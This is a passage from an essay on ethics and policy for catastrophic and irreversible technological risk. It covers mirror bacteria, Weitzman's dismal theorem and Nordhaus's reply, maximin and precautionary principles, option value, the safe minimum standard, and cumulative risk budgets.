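The smaller the benefit that people give up, the less their values have to agree for them to support the same limit. Suppose that creating mirror bacteria carried a one-in-10,000 risk of human extinction, a figure chosen only for illustration. At $10 million a life, an American who cares only about her own life should count this risk as a cost of $1,000. Her neighbour, who also cares 98 times as much about preventing the end of humanity as about preventing his own death, should count it as $99,000. Both should support a ban if mirror bacteria would save each of them $100 on medicines, but only the neighbour should if the saving were $5,000.

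Governments managed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer partly because manufacturers could replace them in refrigerators and spray cans at a tolerable cost. Fossil fuels have been much harder to give up, although most governments agree that burning them is dangerous.

People also need to be able to see when someone breaks a limit. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them. For now, building a mirror bacterium would take a lot of money and rare skills, which would make the project harder to hide. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which could reveal some attempts.

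As the technology becomes cheaper, more people will be able to break the limit. If ten teams can make a mirror bacterium and each is 99.9% likely to respect a ban on making one, there is a 1% chance that at least one will break it. With a thousand such teams, the chance is 63%. Almost universal agreement may be enough while the technology is difficult, but not once it is easy. No agreement can bind someone who wants the catastrophe.

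The essayist Goetz objects that people who hold back from a technology lose out to those who use it. His objection is weak for mirror bacteria, which would offer their maker a small commercial advantage at most and could kill the maker too. It is much stronger for a technology that brings large profits at a risk of three in a million, because those who use it will almost certainly survive to enjoy them. If the technology raises a country's growth from 2% a year to 3%, after a century its economy will be 2.7 times the size of that of a country that abstained. If it raises growth only to 2.1%, the difference will be 10%, which the abstaining country could probably tolerate. An agreement that binds everyone removes the disadvantage, but it depends on enforcement.

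### Whether agreement is more than instrumental reasoning

A committed egoist could take part in much of this, since she can trade favours, accept a truce and support a ban on mirror bacteria for her own ends. Agreeing is instrumentally rational in these cases, but it can produce results that she could not achieve by reasoning alone. Before 2024 a biologist might have tried to build a mirror cell without knowing that her colleagues thought it dangerous. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post about the warning, calls the threat avoidable "only if we have common knowledge of it". A public agreement can help create that knowledge by showing each laboratory that the others know about the danger and expect everyone to hold back.

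Rawls and Dewey both ask for more than instrumental rationality. In Rawls's consensus, people keep to a principle even once they are strong enough to break it, which is instrumentally rational only if their ends include the principle or something that supports it. Dewey wants people to revise their ends, whereas expected utility theory takes an agent's preferences as given. But people with settled, selfish preferences can reason well without accepting either suggestion.

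Future generations cannot take part in these agreements. If all the participants cared only about the next 50 years, they could unanimously approve an experiment that would make life 1% better over that period but carry a 0.5% risk of extinction. A single participant who cared about later generations could block the experiment if running it required everyone's consent, but not if banning it did.

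## Planning rules for irreversible technological risk

A public body that licenses dangerous research can't ask future people for their consent, and it can rarely wait until people alive today agree about values. Its officials need a rule they can apply across cases. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have proposed several such rules, mostly for environmental problems, and each assumes something about what matters.

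### Pricing a catastrophe

Many governments use cost-benefit analysis. Officials put a price on each possible effect of a project, multiply it by the effect's probability, and approve the project if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner argued for applying this method to disasters that could end human life.

If a life is valued at $10 million, a three-in-a-million risk of extinction has an expected cost of about $10 billion for the roughly 340 million people in the United States. An American agency should therefore refuse an experiment with that risk unless it would be worth more than $10 billion to Americans. This calculation does not depend on concern for future generations. The agency could add the losses of foreigners or later generations, but it would first have to decide how much weight to give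 them.

The price people put on avoiding small risks of death is less reliable for large risks. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and no sum would persuade most people to accept certain death. If officials used the same price for a 10% risk of extinction, they would greatly underestimate the cost of that risk.

### The dismal theorem

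Officials also need probabilities. Posner remarked that the low and often unknown probability of a disaster frustrates attempts to respond to it rationally. Weitzman (2009) quotes this remark in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* and shows that an unknown probability can dominate a cost-benefit analysis.

Suppose a planner asks how much people should give up today so that people in two centuries will have one extra unit of consumption for certain. The poorer those people are, the more the unit is worth to them. If relative risk aversion is 2 and they consume a fraction c of what we do, it is worth 1/c² times as much to them as it would be to us. Since c is uncertain, the planner takes an average:

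value of a sure future unit = β × E[1/c²]

Here β is the weight given to the future after discounting for pure time preference, and E means the expected value. If the logarithm of c follows a bell curve whose spread the planner knows, the average is finite. But she has to estimate the spread from limited observations, and the true spread may be wider than her estimate. When she allows for every possible spread, the resulting curve resembles a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails, so the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse.

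Consumption might fall to a hundredth, a ten-thousandth or a hundred-millionth of today's level, with the number of zeros doubling each time. If the probability of a fall shrinks with the tenth power of the number of zeros, each fall is about 1,000 times less likely than the one before. But the value of an extra unit of consumption rises 10,000-fold from the first fall to the second, and 100-million-fold from the second to the third. Worse outcomes therefore add more and more to the average value of an extra unit, which is infinite. More observations make the tail of the distribution thinner, but no finite number of them makes the average finite.

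People would die long before their consumption fell that far, so Weitzman sets a floor on consumption at which civilisation perishes. The floor depends on a number λ, which measures how much society would pay to avoid a small risk of its own destruction. With relative risk aversion of 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. Under his dismal theorem, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ grows, however many observations the planner has.

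Nobody knows what λ should be. With the same risk aversion, Jones's utility function has the same form, with λ equal to 6. That puts the floor at a seventh of today's consumption, where an extra unit of consumption is worth 49 times as much as it is today. That multiple rises to about 10,000 if λ is 100, and to about a million if λ is 1,000.

### Nordhaus's reply

The economist Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the reply in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), showing that fat tails alone do not make the expected loss infinite.

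Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of today's level is proportional to c³. Halving c makes the outcome one-eighth as likely. If relative risk aversion is 2, halving c also roughly doubles the loss of utility, so each further halving adds a quarter as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total is finite. If relative risk aversion is 4, each halving multiplies the loss by eight, which offsets the lower probability, so every halving adds the same amount and the total is infinite. In general, if the exponent is a, the expected loss is infinite when relative risk aversion is at least a + 1. Weitzman's distribution has a much fatter tail because he applies the power law to the logarithm of consumption.

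Nordhaus estimated the exponent a from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for all the disasters in his sample and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He takes 3 as a round figure and concludes that relative risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find.

This is less reassuring than it looks. Nordhaus applies the threshold of 4 to the value of a sure future unit, but this value rises faster than the loss of utility as people get poorer, so its threshold is *a*. His round figure for *a* is 3, but the evidence from the worst disasters implies only about 2.4, which is not far above the relative risk aversion of 2 that Weitzman suggests. The data also come from countries that could usually trade with an intact outside world, so we can't learn much from them about the end of civilisation.

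Nordhaus is more persuasive about what follows if losses have no limit. On Weitzman's original assumptions, we should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰. Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If an asteroid caused an infinite expected loss but nothing could stop it, the loss would give us no reason to act.

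The two economists also disagreed about how much the climate could warm. Weitzman guessed that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually bring a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, though he called these figures unbelievably crude. Nordhaus objected to how he had combined earlier studies, and used ice-core records to argue for an upper limit of about 12°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a narrower range, judging that a doubling of carbon dioxide would very likely bring between 2°C and 5°C of warming, not counting some slow feedbacks that Weitzman had included.

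Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) and later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details (Weitzman 2011). The most important of these ideas still holds despite Nordhaus's criticism. A floor on consumption removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on where the planner puts the floor.

Nordhaus offers a practical way to check for this problem. To decide how far from a fault people must build, officials might plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years and settle on 100 metres. They can then repeat the analysis for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. If the distance soon stops changing, they can use it. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, 400 and then 1,000, cost-benefit analysis can't determine the distance, and they need another rule.

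### Choosing the best worst case

Precautionary principles are the usual alternative when probabilities are missing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger 1998 Wingspread Statement calls for precautions even if some causes and effects are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with an activity.

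Neither version tells officials how to choose between particular options, so some philosophers turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Applied everywhere, it would be absurd. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin favours the first, even if the 5 is extremely unlikely. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore argued in 2006, drawing on Rawls, that we should use maximin only when four conditions hold:

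- The decision-makers can't know the probabilities, or can estimate them only very insecurely.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Mirror bacteria seem to meet all four conditions, since the danger is grave and realistic, its probability is unknown, and people would lose little by doing without them. A technology that might end ageing clearly fails the second condition, because many people care a great deal about living longer. People who agree on the rule may still disagree about whether a technology meets the conditions, and the second and third conditions depend on their values.

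*There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's rule captures our intuitions about precaution, and suggests that several practices from navigation would do better together. A planner can use the rule where it fits without settling that dispute, but she needs a reason to pay special attention to the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes a dislike of unknown probabilities from a tendency to give worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are known, and argues that the second is the better foundation. If so, precaution rests on the same kind of attitude as risk-weighted utility, and a planner who doesn't share it can reject the rule without being inconsistent.

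Cautious planners can disagree about which choice is cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might be useless, and would in any case harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result of adding the chemical is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. But doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than adding the chemical, while adding it could turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing. Minimising the largest possible regret therefore favours adding it.

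### When every option is dangerous

In the lake example, doing nothing has a better worst case, but often both action and inaction could end in catastrophe. A government that bans research on dangerous viruses lowers the risk of a laboratory leak, but it may also leave the world without a vaccine when a natural virus appears. If extinction is the worst case either way, maximin can't choose between the two options. Nor can it settle whether to run an experiment that carries a small risk of catastrophe but would reduce a larger one.

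Gardiner's fourth condition offers a partial answer. According to the philosopher Hopster, scholars agree that only a realistic threat justifies precaution, so a planner may ignore a far-fetched scenario in which the ban itself ends the world. But a natural pandemic is a realistic threat. When both threats are realistic, she has to judge which is more likely or how much each option would reduce the danger, and maximin was meant for cases where she can't make such judgments.

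The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a more flexible rule, under which officials should take special precautions against the worst outcomes when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons for it in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians delay precautions when the costs come now and the benefits much later. And officials may not know the probabilities.

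His first two reasons are compatible with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They support doing the analysis properly and resisting pressure to delay, and a self-interested public could want both when the danger is near. Only the third could justify spending more than the analysis recommends, and it does not settle how much more. A government could accept the principle and still be unsure whether to spend $1 billion or $100 billion on a precaution.

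### Paying to wait

Officials can sometimes wait for more information instead of choosing between approval and a permanent ban. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a simple comparison of benefits and harms leaves out one loss from an irreversible decision, the chance to use what one learns later. The value of keeping that chance is called option value.

Suppose a technology would bring benefits of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10% chance that releasing it would also do permanent harm of 120. If the planner holds it back for the first period, scientists will find out whether it is dangerous.

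| Plan | If it is safe (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Wait, and release it only if it is safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Never release it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner who compared only release and a permanent ban would release the technology. Waiting is better still, although she gives up a whole period's benefits. It is better only because of what she will learn. If she waited and learned nothing, release in the second period would be worth 10 − 12 = −2, so she would never release it.

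The research must also detect danger at least 91% of the time to make waiting worthwhile, assuming the planner releases the technology whenever it finds none. If it detects danger only half the time, waiting is worth just 3.5, so she should release the technology at once. A greater possible harm would strengthen the case for waiting.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends that regulators pay to keep their options open when they don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is. This requires no special concern for future generations, since Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting to learn more follows from maximising expected utility. A selfish planner would also wait if she expected to benefit from what she learned.

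People may die waiting for a technology's benefits, as in Bostrom's timing model. Delay also helps little if the danger would appear only after release, or if a rival would release the technology anyway.

### The safe minimum standard

Some losses seem to matter for reasons beyond the information they destroy. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. He therefore distinguishes the option value of staying flexible from the idea that some things are unique and that nothing could make up for losing them. Someone who thinks of a species as unique in this way may want to protect it even if scientists have nothing more to learn from it.

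In 1952, the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a rule for such cases called the safe minimum standard. Under this rule, officials should keep enough of a species or resource for it to survive. Another economist, Richard Bishop, later added an exception for when the cost to society is unacceptably large. Suppose that saving a rare plant would cost $50 million and officials estimate its benefits at $30 million. Officials using cost-benefit analysis would let the plant die, while those following the safe minimum standard would save it unless the $50 million cost was unacceptable.

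A government could forbid any technology with a realistic chance of causing human extinction, unless the losses from doing without it were unacceptable. This rule would prohibit risking extinction for slightly better phones, for example, even if the expected benefits exceeded the expected harms. Applying it doesn't require precise probabilities, but people would have to agree that an irreversible loss deserves more protection than its estimated monetary value would suggest.

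The weak point is the word "unacceptable", because people disagree about what it covers. In 1978 the United States Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to protect the snail darter, a small fish. Congress then created a committee that could exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act if the case for them was strong enough. The committee refused to exempt the dam, but Congress exempted it anyway in 1979. The dispute could be much sharper for a dangerous technology. Someone dying of old age might find it unacceptable to give up a cure for ageing, while a healthy young person might think humanity could easily wait for one.

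### A budget for risk

None of these rules prevents officials from accepting one small risk after another until the total is large. A cumulative risk budget sets the total in advance. Suppose a government wants the chance of catastrophe over the next 10,000 years to stay below 10%. If r is the risk in each of the 100 centuries, the limit is reached when

1 − (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ = 0.1

which gives r = 0.105%, or about one in 950 per century. A single decision with a 1% risk uses up 9.5 centuries' allowance. Ten such decisions would use up almost the whole budget, and an eleventh would exceed it. The risk attributed to Compton is small by this standard, since humanity could take it about 350 times a century.

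The budget makes officials consider how the risk from their decision adds to the risks from earlier and later ones, and it gives each generation a limit. That limit depends on values. Someone who cares only about the next 50 years has no reason to preserve an allowance for the year 9000, while someone who wants humanity to last a million years with the same 10% risk must keep the average risk per century to about one in 95,000. The budget also ignores benefits, so it treats a 0.1% risk taken to cure all disease like one taken to make a better phone. It should also count the dangers an action removes as well as those it creates.

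Toby Ord estimates this century's existential risk at about one in six. If this is right, this century alone exceeds the total risk budgeted for 10,000 years, and its risk would have to be about 160 times lower to meet the budget's average per century.

### Cutting risk in one century

No generation can hold later ones to a limit on existential risk, and Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises calculations that overlook this. Bostrom claimed in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, because humanity could last another billion years and include 10¹⁶ people. But to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep its average risk below two in a million per century for the whole billion years. People today can lower the risk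 in their own century and perhaps the next few, but they have much less influence over the rest of those ten million centuries.

Suppose the risk to humanity's survival is the same in every century. If it is 20%, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, raises that to five. If the risk is 1%, the same change raises expected survival from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is only one century in both cases. The same partial cut in this century's risk adds less time when later centuries are more dangerous. Cutting it by a tenth of a percentage point adds ten years if later centuries each carry a 1% risk, but only half a year if they carry 20%. People who argue for reducing risk may therefore weaken their case by stressing how dangerous the world is.

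Assumptions about future risk can greatly change the estimated value of a safety policy. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie analyzed a $250 billion program that would reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. One of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved, counting a million years of future people. Thorstad assumes that total risk is 20% per century and that the program reduces biological risk only in this century, which raises the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life. He compares this with about $100 for the best global health charities. But a government that valued every year of life at $250,000, the figure in Jones's calculation, should still pay for the program. Thorstad's argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that preventing extinction matters astronomically more than everything else than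 it is against ordinary spending on safety.

Thorstad adds that there may be far fewer future people than such calculations assume. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. In the earlier comparison of three views, the acceptable risk under the total view was only 0.4 in a million for making present lives 1% better, assuming 100 trillion future people. With 25 billion, the acceptable risk is about 1,400 in a million. But nobody can predict fertility for thousands of years, and even a 1% chance of 100 trillion future people would lower the acceptable risk to about 40 in a million.

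The best-known reply to Thorstad is that the present may be unusually dangerous. If risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low, which Ord thinks plausible, surviving this century is worth far more. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century. Removing this century's risk would then add 200 centuries to expected survival, instead of the one it would add if risk stayed at 20%. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the gain is still about 28 centuries.

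Thorstad thinks there are good reasons to doubt that risk will fall by many orders of magnitude and stay low. Later generations would have to keep it low even when dangerous technology offered them large benefits, and they too might care more about themselves than about posterity. These doubts are fair, but a planner can act on the possibility that risk will fall without being confident that it will. If she sees only a one-in-ten chance that risk will fall to 0.1% after this century, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20%, removing this century's risk is worth about 21 centuries. She should also look for measures that keep later risk low, such as durable safety institutions, since their value doesn't depend on the danger passing by itself.

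### The premises behind the rules

Which of these rules a public body can justify depends partly on what the people it serves care about.

| Rule | Is present self-interest enough? | Does it require special aversion to irreversible loss? | Does it require concern for future people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Yes, if it counts only present people | No | Only if it counts later people's losses |
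| Best worst case, under Gardiner's conditions | Yes, if the worst case threatens people now alive | Not as such, but gains above the guaranteed minimum must matter little | Only if the worst case falls on later people |
| Sunstein's catastrophic harm principle | Yes, for dangers in the near future | No | Yes, for distant dangers |
| Option value | Yes, if people now alive will benefit from what they learn | No | No |
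| Safe minimum standard | Only if people now alive would mind the loss enough | Yes | Only if the protection is for later people |
| Risk budget over 10,000 years | No | Yes, because no benefit can raise the limit | Yes |
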